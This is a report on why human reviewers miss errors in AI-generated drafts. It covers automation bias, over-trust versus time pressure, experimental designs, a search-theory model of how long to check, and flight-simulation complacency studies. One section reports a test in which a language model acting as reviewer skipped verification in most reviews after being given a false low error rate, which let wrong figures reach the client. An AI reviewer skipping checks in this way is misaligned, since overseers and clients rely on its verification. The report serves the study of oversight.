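# Misplaced trust or lack of time: experiments on why reviewers miss errors in AI output

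## Why a missed error does not show its cause

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone acts on it. For example, a doctor reads a reply to a patient that a language model drafted, a programmer reads generated code, or a radiologist looks at an X-ray on which software has already marked suspicious spots. Review works only if the person catches the AI's mistakes, and people often miss them. There are two competing explanations: reviewers may trust the AI more than they should, or they may have too little time, and too much else to do, to check its output properly.

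Suppose a doctor approves an AI draft that advises a patient to take a painkiller, although the patient's record lists an allergy to it. The draft was open on her screen for twenty seconds, and she changed nothing. Perhaps she believes the system almost never makes such mistakes, so she saw no reason to open the record. Or perhaps she knows that one draft in twenty contains a mistake, but has forty more to get through before her clinic starts. The computer's log would be the same in both cases. A longer look would not have settled the cause either. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes human-factors studies in which some people consulted all the information they needed to refute the machine and still followed it, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

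The remedy for missed errors depends on the cause, since warning doctors about errors does not help if they have no time to check, nor does giving them more time if they see no need to. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, made this argument about software that marks possible tumours on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). When a reader of mammograms misses a tumour that the software did not mark, designers tend to blame complacency and prescribe training. But in the breast-screening study the paper draws on, some readers made more errors on some cases when they used the software, and this could happen even among readers who said they mistrusted it. Requiring readers to record a provisional verdict before they see the software's marks stops them from skipping their own search, but it can backfire because the extra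 step takes time, and shortage of time may be why they were searching badly.

### What the terms mean

Automation bias means following or deferring to automated output instead of checking it against other available evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, as relying too much on automated output while discounting contradictory information. Neither definition names a cause, but some others include possible causes. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI assisted CRDM* (clinical reasoning and decision-making) describes automation bias as uncritical acceptance of an AI recommendation, "potentially due to time pressure", or to a clinician's lack of confidence in the task. A hospital that diagnoses automation bias in this sense still does not know whether its staff need more time or better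 information about the tool.

The bias can produce commission errors and omission errors. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong automated advice, as when a student leaves out a safe medicine because of a false alert. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when the student prescribes a harmful medicine and no alert appears. A reviewer of AI drafts can make both, by keeping a false sentence or by not noticing that the draft lacks a necessary warning.

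Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. Alberdi and colleagues report the psychologist Neville Moray's objection that the term blames operators when the trouble often lies in the tool. The term also suggests contentment, which does not fit well with the finding in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

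Overreliance means accepting AI output when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a behaviour rather than a feeling or attitude. This definition is useful because an observer can count behaviour without guessing at motives. But the paper also calls overreliance the behavioural consequence of excessive trust, then lists saving time and reducing workload among the other reasons people rely on a system. If people also rely on AI for those reasons, excessive trust cannot be part of the definition. The paper also counts overreliance among 1,339 reported AI incidents, using three language models to label cases in which people relied on a system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. Such a count can show that nobody checked the output well enough, but not how much time they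 had to check it.

Three more terms describe causes of missed errors. Over-trust is the belief that the AI's error rate is lower than it is. Time pressure is a time limit shorter than the reviewer would choose for the decision. Workload covers all the demands on a reviewer's attention, including concurrent tasks and waiting cases, so a reviewer can have a heavy workload without any deadline.

Medical writing often names misplaced trust and lack of time together as causes of missed errors. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload, task complexity, time constraints and trust in the system as making automation bias more likely. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a tool's errors when the tool has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is ending. All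 of these conditions may contribute, but a doctor at the end of a busy night, using a tool that has been right all week, faces them together. If she misses an error, watching her work cannot show which of them caused it.

### Seeded errors, fixed accuracy and a control without AI

Separating the causes takes an experiment in which the researchers know where the mistakes are. In ordinary work, nobody knows which drafts are wrong until somebody checks them, and checking is what the experiment is meant to study. Researchers therefore plant mistakes, called seeded errors, and record whether the reviewer catches each one. Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe medicines in simulated cases. Each case included one medicine that the patient should not receive under any circumstances, so prescribing it could not be a defensible judgement. Bengio and colleagues mention a proposal for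 "reliance drills", which monitor staff for over-reliance on AI. An employer could plant mistakes in such a drill to measure how often staff miss them, but the miss rate would not show why.

Planting errors makes an experiment less realistic. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. Of the last 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. A clinic would be unlikely to keep using a tool that is wrong in 30% of cases, and readers who see that many mistakes may become warier than they would be at work, so the share of errors they miss cannot be applied to practice. Comparisons between groups who see the same planted errors are more reliable than the absolute figures.

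For those comparisons, the AI's accuracy has to be the same in every condition. Suppose reviewers catch half of all mistakes whether or not they are in a hurry, but the AI is wrong in 5% of the unhurried group's drafts and 10% of the hurried group's. Out of 1,000 drafts each, the unhurried group misses 25 mistakes and the hurried group misses 50, so hurry seems to have doubled the missed errors even though it had no effect on the reviewing. Reviewers who see more mistakes also revise their opinion of the tool, so the groups then differ in trust as well as time. Equal error rates are not enough if one group's errors are harder to spot. Lyell and colleagues addressed this by randomly assigning cases to conditions for each student.

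The last requirement is a no-AI control, a condition in which people do the same task under the same pressure but without AI output. It is needed because tired and hurried people make mistakes without AI too, as do rested people who find the task hard. In the prescribing experiment, students missed the harmful medicine in 77.8% of cases when the software wrongly failed to flag it, and in 49.1% when they worked without any alerts. The faulty support accounts for the difference of 28.7 percentage points, and the other misses would have happened anyway. Interrupting students who worked without alerts raised their misses by 8.9 points, which hints at the effect of pressure alone, but a difference that small could be chance in a sample of that size.

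Dratsch and colleagues instead compared readings made with right and wrong suggestions. Their least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong; for the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These large drops combine the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. Measuring how far wrong suggestions lowered accuracy below the radiologists' unaided level requires readings without suggestions.

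### A worked example with four cells

Two levels of time, each with or without AI output, give four conditions, which researchers call a two-by-two design. The percentages below are invented and show the share of seeded cases that end with a wrong answer in each condition. The cases are the same in all four conditions. With AI, the person receives a wrong draft, and without AI, the person works the case out alone.

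| | Ample time | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI output | 10% | 25% |
| With wrong AI output | 30% | 45% or 60% |

With ample time, AI output raises the error rate by 30 − 10 = 20 points. Without AI, hurry raises it by 25 − 10 = 15 points. If the two effects add, the error rate in the last cell, for hurried people with AI output, should be 10 + 20 + 15 = 45%. The interaction is the effect of AI output under time pressure minus its effect without pressure. If the last cell holds 45%, AI output adds 45 − 25 = 20 points under pressure, the same as with ample time, so the interaction is 20 − 20 = 0. Hurried reviewers do worse in this case, but AI output harms them no more than it harms the others. If the last cell holds 60%, AI output adds 60 − 25 = 35 points under pressure, so the interaction is 35 − 20 = 15 points, and hurry makes people more susceptible to the AI's mistakes.

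A study that had only the last cell would report that hurried reviewers let 45% of errors through. That figure alone would not show how many of the misses were due to automation bias, and a reader might attribute them all to it. In the table above, 25 of those 45 points would occur without any AI. If hurried people without AI also got 45% of the cases wrong, the AI output would do no harm at all.

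Adding one more cell is not enough to separate the ordinary effect of hurry from its interaction with AI output. Researchers who always show the AI output and vary only the time would see errors rise from 30% to 45%, or from 30% to 60%. In the first case, the ordinary effect of hurry accounts for the whole 15-point rise. In the second, it accounts for half of the 30-point rise, and the interaction accounts for the other half. Without the top row, researchers cannot tell how much each contributes, and they may describe a general effect of hurry as a growing dependence on AI. They can still answer the practical question of how many errors extra time would remove with this tool in place.

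The interaction may also be negative. If hurried people ignored the AI and the last cell fell to 35%, the AI output would add 10 points under pressure and 20 without pressure, an interaction of −10. This is plausible because findings on time pressure conflict. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias among pathologists, cites Rice and colleagues (2008) for greater dependence on automation under time constraints and Rieger and Manzey (2022) for less. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, similarly found that some users overloaded by a system defer to the AI to save effort, while others stop using it because it complicates the task, and that nobody yet understands who will do which.

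Whether hurry and AI interact can also depend on the scale. Many statistical analyses use odds, the chance of an error divided by the chance of none, and multiply effects where the example above adds them. Without AI, hurry triples the odds of error, from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 3. If it also tripled them with AI, the error rate with both hurry and AI would be about 56%. So a rate of 45%, which meant no interaction in percentage points, is a negative interaction in odds, and 60% is a very small positive one. Claims that pressure "amplifies" automation bias therefore need to state which scale they use.

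### Four ways to put a reviewer under pressure

Experimenters can create pressure by setting a deadline, adding a concurrent task, giving reviewers a queue or making corrections more laborious. They often describe the results in the same words, although each method puts the reviewer in a different situation.

Under a tight enough deadline, reviewers must decide before they can check the AI's output properly, whatever they think of the AI. Experiments with such deadlines therefore test what people do when proper checking is impossible. A concurrent task still lets reviewers check the output, but checking takes attention away from the other task. Which of the two suffers depends partly on which one the experimenter told reviewers to put first.

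A queue does not limit how long a reviewer can spend on a case, but each extra minute of checking makes someone else wait longer. The queue therefore increases how much other work is delayed or lost for each minute spent checking. A reviewer who checks less as the queue grows may have made a reasonable decision on behalf of the people waiting.

When correcting a mistake takes more effort, a reviewer may notice it and still leave it, because accepting takes one click and repairing takes several steps. Bengio and colleagues report an experiment with 2,784 people on an AI-assisted annotation task, in which participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Participants with favourable attitudes toward AI also corrected fewer, so the experiment found a cause from each side of the dispute. A count of uncorrected errors does not by itself show how many people missed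 a mistake and how many saw it and left it.

Outside the laboratory, the AI itself may put reviewers under pressure. Alberdi and colleagues point out that software tuned to miss few tumours usually produces more false marks, and that readers spend time and thought dismissing these marks, which leaves less of both for searching the rest of the image. A reader can then miss a tumour because of the software without having deferred to it. In a two-by-two table, this harm would count as an effect of AI output even though trust did not cause it.

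### Finding out what reviewers believe

Even a complete four-cell table contains no measure of trust. The 20 points that AI output adds when reviewers have ample time could come from people who think the AI never makes mistakes, or just as easily from people who know its faults but do not want to use the time they have. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter must measure trust or change it.

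Experimenters usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Alberdi and colleagues note that people's stated trust in a tool predicts well how often they use it. But liking AI in general is not the same as over-trusting it, since a reviewer can be enthusiastic about a system and still know its error rate accurately. It would be more informative to ask reviewers how many drafts in a hundred they expect to be wrong, because the experimenter can compare their answer with the true number. When the questions come after the task, people who have just approved a string of drafts may also describe their trust in a way that makes sense of what they did.

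Changing trust gives firmer evidence about cause. Experimenters can state an error rate, telling one group that the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and another that it is wrong in 30%, while showing both the same output. They can also let people experience an error rate. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct so that readers would trust the system before its mistakes began. Giving everyone the same history sets the level of trust but does not test its effect. To test it, some readers would have to start with a run of mistakes and then see the same later cases as the others. Telling people how reliable a system is may also fail to change their trust. In laboratory experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, which Alberdi and colleagues summarise, participants were told that the automated aid was not completely reliable and that their other instruments were. Many still followed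 the aid when the instruments contradicted it.

Skitka and colleagues attributed those errors to complacency or reduced vigilance. This is close to the over-trust view, which holds that reviewers skip the check because they think it is unnecessary. If so, learning the true error rate should make them check more, and they should leave most of any extra time unused. On the lack-of-time view, reviewers would check if they could. Extra time should then lead them to check more and catch more errors, while learning the error rate should change little because they already knew they should check.

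The view that reviewers ration their attention sensibly overlaps with both explanations, misplaced trust and lack of time. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon argued, as Alberdi and colleagues report, that operators may know an aid is unreliable and still choose to depend on it, to save their mental resources for other tasks. A mammogram reader who has learned that unmarked areas are nearly always healthy will search them less, which is correct on average, but will miss the occasional tumour that the software failed to mark. Ibrahim and colleagues make a related point about language models, that users have limited time and mental capacity and may accept output unverified when a task demands more than they have. Checking less is sensible only if the errors that another minute would catch matter less than the work that minute would displace. That comparison requires both the AI's error rate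 and the value of the reviewer's time, so trust and time belong in a single formula for how long to check.

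## How long a reviewer should check: a model with trust and time in it

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, gives one formula for how long to check a draft. Its mathematics comes from search theory, which, according to Richardson (1986) in *Search Theory*, began in the Second World War with the antisubmarine work of Bernard Koopman and his colleagues for the US Navy. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, describes the field's basic problem as how to spread a limited amount of searching over a space to have the best chance of finding an object there. Lijo credits the checking rule to Koopman (1957) and treats a draft as the simplest case, with only one place to search.

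### When another minute stops paying

A reviewer receives a draft that is wrong with probability q and checks it for V minutes. If it contains an error, her chance of finding it in that time is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. With κ = 5 minutes, she has an 18% chance of finding it within one minute, 63% within five and 86% within ten. The returns shrink because the longer she has looked without finding anything, the less likely it is that an unfound error remains. An error that she finds costs R minutes to repair. An error that she misses costs c minutes later on, and somebody else may have to spend them.

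The expected cost of the draft, in minutes, is therefore

V + q × [(chance of finding) × R + (chance of missing) × c]

One more minute of checking costs one minute. What it saves is the product of three things: the chance that the draft still has an unfound error, q × e^(−V/κ); the rate at which she finds such errors, 1/κ per minute; and the saving from each find, c − R. She should stop when that product has fallen to 1:

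q × e^(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ = 1

Solving for V gives the optimal checking time:

V = κ ln[q(c − R)/κ]

ln is the natural logarithm. If the quantity in square brackets is below 1, even the first moments of checking are worth less than the time they take, and she should not check at all.

Lijo's example sets κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so a missed error takes ten hours to put right. Suppose that 10% of drafts are wrong. At first, checking saves 0.1 × 590/5 = 11.8 minutes for each minute spent. That rate falls to 1 after 5 × ln 11.8 = 12.3 minutes, when the reviewer should stop. By then she has found all but 8.5% of the errors, so 0.85% of all drafts go out wrong.

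A reviewer who knows the error rate and has all the time she wants still misses about one error in twelve. She misses these because finding them would take more time than they are worth, not because she trusts the model too much or is in a hurry. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that nobody can diagnose automation complacency without first working out how much monitoring the error rate warrants. In this example, it warrants 12.3 minutes of checking.

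The 0.85% does not depend on how good the AI is. If 20% of drafts were wrong, the reviewer should check for 15.8 minutes and would still let 0.85% through. A better AI saves her time but does not reduce errors in the finished work until fewer than 0.85% of its drafts are wrong. Below that rate she should stop checking, and every error goes through.

### Trust and time in the same formula

Lijo's basic rule assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate, q. To model over-trust, Lijo replaces q in the reviewer's decision with the rate the reviewer believes, written b here. This report extends Lijo's model by adding w, a weight on each minute of the reviewer's time. A minute of checking counts as one ordinary minute when w = 1, and as three minutes' worth of other work delayed or lost when w = 3.

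Earlier models also put a value on a reviewer's time. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* balances the cost of an inspector's time against the cost of errors. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, have a rule for checking AI drafts that is very close to this one, in which the value of time rises as the queue grows. In their model, reviewers with long queues check less even if they have no cognitive bias.

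With the price included, checking costs wV and a repair costs wR, since the reviewer does the repairs too. A missed error still costs c. The same steps as before lead to

V = κ ln[b(c − wR)/(κw)], or zero if that is negative.

How long she checks depends on her belief b rather than on the true error rate q, which determines how many errors there are to miss. The share of drafts that go out with errors is q × e^(−V/κ). The results for four reviewers follow, with κ, R and c as before and a true error rate of 10%.

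| Believed error rate | Price of a minute | Checking time | Errors missed | Drafts sent out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | 1 | 12.3 minutes | 8.5% | 0.85% |
| 2.5% | 1 | 5.4 minutes | 34% | 3.4% |
| 10% (correct) | 3.81 | 5.4 minutes | 34% | 3.4% |
| 2.5% | 3.81 | none | 100% | 10% |

The second reviewer trusts the AI too much, while the third knows exactly how often it is wrong but has little time to spare. Both check for the same amount of time and miss the same share of errors, so no one could tell from records of their time and errors which one trusts the AI too much.

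The two reviewers' decisions would match under any relation between checking time and the chance of finding an error, not only the exponential curve. Belief and price affect the decision only through b(c/w − R), the number of her own minutes a reviewer expects to save if checking is certain to find any error. That number is about 14.75 for both reviewers, so they face the same decision.

Other causes can produce the same record. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who loses less, or more, from a failure than the institution does, and shows that such a worker may rationally reduce oversight. In the example above, a reviewer who knows the error rate and is in no hurry would also check for 5.4 minutes if she treated a missed error as a loss of 157 minutes instead of 600. Lack of skill would produce a different record. A reviewer who needs 20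 minutes on average to find an error also lets 3.4% of drafts through with an error, but she spends 21.6 minutes on each draft.

### What each remedy would do

If the over-trusting reviewer is told the true error rate and believes it, her checking time rises from 5.4 to 12.3 minutes. A longer deadline leaves it at 5.4. The reviewer who is short of time checks for 12.3 minutes only if the value of her time falls back to 1, for example because colleagues take some of her cases.

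A strong enough warning about errors would also make the hurried reviewer check longer, even though her problem is lack of time. If she believed that 40% of drafts were wrong, she would check for 12.3 minutes. But that warning would be false, and it would make matters worse. The extra seven minutes would displace about 26 minutes' worth of other work and save about 14 minutes in errors. Given the value of her other work, she was right to stop at 5.4 minutes.

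The over-trusting reviewer loses by stopping early. If she believes the error rate is m times lower than it is but still checks a little, Lijo puts her expected loss at κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft. With m = 4, as in the table, she saves about 7 minutes on checking and repairs, but the additional errors she misses cause about 15 minutes of damage, for a net loss of about 8 minutes. Managers who track only her speed would see an improvement, because that measure leaves out the damage.

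When both causes are present, either remedy helps. For the reviewer in the last row, correcting her belief cuts the share of wrong drafts from 10% to 3.4%, and so does making her time less scarce. Adding the other remedy then cuts it to 0.85%. A hospital that issued a warning first and added staff later would credit the warning with a reduction of 6.6 percentage points and the staffing with 2.5. If it had added staff first, it would credit the staffing with 6.6 points and the warning with 2.5. A remedy that works well therefore shows that its cause was present, but not that it was the main cause.

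### Interactions that arise without any change in trust

In the table, raising the price of a minute adds 2.5 points to the error rate of the reviewer who knows the AI's faults and 6.6 points to that of the reviewer who over-trusts it. The second reviewer believed throughout that the AI's error rate was 2.5%, so the larger increase does not show that pressure made her trust it more. At the higher price of 3.81, checking is worthwhile only if the reviewer believes the AI's error rate is above 3.4%, so she stopped checking. At the lower price, her belief of 2.5% was high enough to justify checking.

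The same thing happens in a comparison with a no-AI control. Suppose that people who do the task alone get 2% of cases wrong without time pressure and 3% with it (both figures are invented). Among over-trusting reviewers, AI output adds 1.4 percentage points to the error rate without pressure and 7 points with it, an interaction of 5.6 points. Even among reviewers who know the AI's error rate exactly, AI output lowers errors by about 1.2 points without pressure and raises them by 0.4 with it, an interaction of about 1.5 points. An experimenter who found either result could conclude that pressure made people check the AI's work less, but not that it made them trust the AI more.

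Here too, the comparison depends on whether the effects are added or multiplied. Over-trust alone and time pressure alone each quadruple the share of drafts that go out wrong. If the effects multiplied, 13.6% of drafts would go out wrong with both, which is more than the AI gets wrong in the first place. The actual figure is 10%, more than adding the effects would give but less than multiplying them would.

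A deadline of 5.4 minutes per draft forces the reviewer who knows the error rate to stop early, which raises her share of wrong drafts from 0.85% to 3.4%. It doesn't affect the over-trusting reviewer, who would have stopped at 5.4 minutes anyway. Time pressure from a queue, by contrast, hurt the over-trusting reviewer more. Experiments with deadlines and experiments with queues could therefore find opposite interactions between trust and time pressure, even if their participants held the same beliefs.

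### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested the trust part of the model using Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, as the reviewer. The drafts were briefs with nine financial figures from three companies' quarterly reports, which were filed after the models' training data was collected. Each brief contained either no error or one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's statement at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check the whole brief. Its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and an error that reached the client as 10 hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and was worth doing if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

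In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts were wrong. Lijo gave the reviewer the same 40 drafts under two descriptions, one stating the true error rate and the other stating 3%. With the true rate, the reviewer did some checking in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. With the false rate, it made an average of 7.2 fewer lookups per draft and checked nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and wrong figures reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. By the time values in the instructions, the false belief saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of damage.

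All of that damage came from the reviewer not looking up a line that exposed the error. In a third version, Lijo again gave the rate as 3% but told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the model called the figure unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs went out wrong. Across all three versions, the reviewer corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed it, so there was no sign of the "looking but not seeing" that researchers have found in people.

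The formula was less accurate at predicting how much the reviewer checked. It predicts a gradual increase as the error rate rises, but in a separate set of 120 reviews where the stated error rate was true, 96% used either no lookups or all nine. At a stated error rate of 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three out of four reviews, and from 10% upwards it checked everything in every review. The reviewing model seems to have calculated whether a full check was worthwhile, and it often wrote the calculation down.

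As Lijo acknowledges, the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. It used a single model that was given the costs, and a model that uses figures from its instructions to do the sums is partly just following those instructions. People rarely know what a missed error costs, and they can get bored, tired or worried about blame. Lijo also did not vary the price of the reviewer's time, so the experiment tests only one of the two explanations for missed errors.

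### Where the formulas fail

Lijo's formulas assume that a draft has at most one error that matters, that the chance of finding it follows the exponential curve, and that a repaired draft is sound. They also assume that the reviewer minimises the expected total cost, given what she believes, and counts the cost of missed errors even if others bear it. Finally, they assume that she decides in advance how long to check and reads for that long even if she finds something sooner. The extension with a price keeps these assumptions and adds that every minute costs the same, which is doubtful near the end of a shift.

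Some results depend on the model's assumptions more than others. If the reviewer stops at the first error she finds, the share of drafts that go out wrong is no longer quite constant. It falls from 0.84% when the AI is wrong in 2% of drafts to 0.77% at 10% and 0.60% at 30%. With differently shaped detection curves, the optimal time no longer rises with the logarithm of the error rate. If the search can be completed, as it was after nine lookups, a reviewer may catch everything. With any detection curve, believing in a lower error rate or facing a higher price never makes the optimal check longer, because both lower b(c/w − R).

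Some evidence suggests that people's searches follow the exponential curve, but it comes from looking at objects. Pasternak, Lidror and Engel (1989), in *The effect of the incidence of defect on orange inspection time*, ran 188 tests in an Israeli packing house, each with 1,000 oranges. They set the pace, and the inspectors did not know they were being tested. At an average of 3.6 minutes per thousand oranges, inspectors removed 46% of the seriously defective fruit; at 13.9 minutes, they removed 72%. For slight defects, the figures were 14% and 38%. Exponential curves fitted these results fairly well, although the curve for serious defects implies that inspectors would catch about a quarter of them in zero time. The share they caught did not depend on whether 10% or 50% of the fruit was bad.

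An error may not be visible in the text under review. A doctor can read an AI draft for an hour without noticing that a prescription is dangerous if the patient's allergy appears only in their medical record. Bartolucci and Vivo allow for this by assuming that some errors remain however long the review lasts. More time helps with such errors only if the reviewer spends it on the right document, in this case the patient's record.

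It is less clear whether people choose the checking time that is optimal under the formula. Drury and Chi (1995), in *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, had ten students inspect circuit boards for faults, and varied both how many boards were defective and what mistakes cost. The students stopped after one or two complete scans of the board, which was optimal in Drury and Chi's own model, where inspectors search systematically. But when the students looked for a single kind of fault, only the kind of fault affected when they stopped. The defect rate and the costs had no effect, although both change the optimal time in Lijo's formula. Ten students are too few to settle the matter, but people may follow a rule such as "look everything over once" and change it only when conditions change a great deal. If so, small changes in a stated error rate or in the time available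 might have no effect, even on reviewers who do miss errors because of over-trust or lack of time.

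## Monitoring with and without other tasks: the 1993 flight simulation

Taking away a person's other tasks is a large change in working conditions. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, made this change in a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants watched for faults that an automatic system had failed to catch, which is a simpler version of reviewing written drafts for errors.

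The study had 40 participants, who worked in four 30-minute sessions. In the main version, they steered by hand to stay on target (the tracking task), managed the simulated aircraft's fuel, and watched a monitoring system that was supposed to detect malfunctions by itself, all at the same time. The system missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to catch those.

Parasuraman and his colleagues varied the system's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some participants, reliability stayed constant at either a low or a high level. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the system's failures than those with varying reliability. In another experiment, where monitoring was the only task, participants caught failures very efficiently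 regardless of the system's reliability.

### What the comparison separates

The gap between the constant and the changing system most likely came from what people had learned to expect. Operators have little reason to keep checking a system that behaves the same way for 20 minutes, but they have good reason to check one that gets worse every so often. Workload cannot explain the gap, because everyone in that comparison had the same three tasks. The gap also took time to appear, which is what we would expect if people were learning from experience. Tiredness would take time to build up too, but the people with the changing system had been working just as long.

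Expectations cannot be the whole explanation either, because the same kinds of automation did no measurable harm when participants no longer had to steer or manage fuel. Parasuraman and colleagues found something close to the interaction in the earlier two-by-two example, except that they compared two patterns of reliability instead of work with and without AI. The pattern mattered a great deal only when people had other tasks to do.

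This is good evidence that competing tasks are part of the cause, but it is weaker evidence about trust than it seems. People who have only gauges to look at will probably look at them whether or not they think it necessary, so these participants may have trusted the constant system as much as the busy participants did without it changing their behavior. Nearly all of them also caught nearly everything, which left little room for reliability to make a difference, so the experiment could have hidden a small effect of trust.

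The comparison between busy and unoccupied people also lacks a control condition without automation. Steering and managing fuel would presumably make anyone worse at watching gauges, with or without automation. May and colleagues (1993) did compare automated with manual monitoring. People caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they caught fewer than people who monitored by hand. Some of the harm therefore comes from having the automation at all.

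### One failure, early or late

Most real systems fail far less often than the ones in these experiments, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, let the automation fail only once. People were more likely to miss the failure when it came late in the task than when it came early, and the complexity of the task also affected whether they noticed it.

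Workload alone cannot explain the effect of time, because the tasks are no heavier in the last ten minutes of a session than in the first ten. People may have come to trust a system that had not yet failed. They may also have become less alert, since detection tends to fall during a long watch even without automation, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. These explanations are hard to separate in an experiment with only one failure, because each minute without a failure gives the operator both more evidence that the system works and more time to get bored.

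Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays. They also tested whether people could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Participants monitored worse as they gained experience with the system. Lack of time doesn't easily explain this decline, because practice should make the flying easier and leave more attention for the displays. The decline fits the over-trust view better, although boredom could again be the cause.

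People also did worse when reading the displays took more thought. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), the dissertation on which this work builds, reports that performance on these demanding displays continued to fall with experience. A display that is hard to read makes each check take more effort, as a second task does. It also makes a check more likely to fail, so the poorer results do not show how much less people were checking.

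### How often should an operator look?

Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued that nobody can diagnose complacency without calculating how much monitoring is warranted, and their objection applies to these experiments. An operator with three tasks cannot watch the gauges all the time, so failures can begin and end while she is rightly looking elsewhere. The number of failures she missed therefore does not show that she checked the gauges too rarely.

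To illustrate this calculation with invented numbers, suppose a fault stays visible on the gauges for 10 seconds, after which it is too late to act. One automatic system misses a fault every 2 minutes, and a better one misses one every 10 minutes. Each look at the gauges takes attention from steering, and missing a fault does as much harm as 100 looks.

A look catches any fault that began in the previous 10 seconds. With the worse system, the chance of such a fault is 10/120, or 1 in 12, so a look is worth 100/12 = 8.3 times what the operator gives up to make it. With the better system, the chance is 10/600, or 1 in 60, and a look is worth 1.7 times what the operator gives up. In both cases the operator should look every 10 seconds, which is just often enough to catch every fault.

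If the steering is made harder, so that each look does four times as much harm, a missed fault is only as bad as 25 looks. In the last row of the table there is no steering, so looking does almost no harm.

| | System misses a fault every 2 minutes | System misses a fault every 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy steering | Worth 8.3 times its cost: look every 10 seconds | Worth 1.7 times its cost: look every 10 seconds |
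| Hard steering | Worth 2.1 times its cost: look every 10 seconds | Worth 0.4 times its cost: do not look |
| No steering | Look every 10 seconds | Look every 10 seconds |

An operator who knows the more reliable system's exact failure rate should ignore the gauges when the steering is hard, and will then miss every fault. Without the steering task, she should catch them all. Anyone who saw only her detection rates would find that reliability matters when she is busy but not when monitoring is her only task. They might call her complacent, although she was right to ignore the gauges while steering.

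This does not explain away the 1993 result. In the example, an operator whose system is constantly poor should look at least as often as one whose system switches between poor and better, however hard the steering is. If the first operator looks less often, she is neglecting the gauges by the standard Moray and Inagaki asked for. But researchers can make that judgement only if they have fixed how much an operator loses by looking at the gauges and by missing a fault.

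Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) took up the challenge in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* by modelling the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. They then scored each participant's strategy. In their model, the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. The top row of the table shows how this can happen. When looking is worthwhile with both systems, how often to look depends on how long a fault stays visible, not on how reliable the system is. The best time to spend checking a draft, by contrast, rises gradually with the error rate.

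Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently than the others, but their monitoring became more efficient over time. If growing trust had caused this shortfall, it should have widened as the system went on working well. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not fit this pattern. Practice at doing the tasks together might explain the improvement, and might also hide some growth in trust.

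Their answer also depends on how heavily they chose to weight missed failures against bad steering. A participant who cared more about steering than they assumed would seem to neglect the gauges even though she was doing what she intended. Moray and Inagaki's objection therefore still applies to most monitoring experiments, in which researchers don't tell participants how serious a missed failure is compared with a moment of bad steering.

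In a 2012 conference paper summarised in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Gemma Innes-Jones suggested dropping the word complacency and asking instead whether the person perceived the risk and, if so, was willing to accept it. That comes close to the distinction between over-trust and lack of time, but people can also be willing to accept a risk for other reasons, such as not having to bear the consequences.

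### Do people who trust more miss more?

If over-trust causes missed failures, people with more trust should miss more of them. Bailey and Scerbo found that trust rose and monitoring worsened as the system became more reliable. In a study of 120 people without pilot training, Singh, Tiwari and Singh also found more complacency with constant high reliability.

If people miss more failures when a system is more reliable, greater trust isn't necessarily the cause. Greater reliability gives people good reason to trust the system more, but it can reduce how much monitoring the system warrants. It also makes failures rarer, and people tend to overlook rare events even when no machine is helping them.

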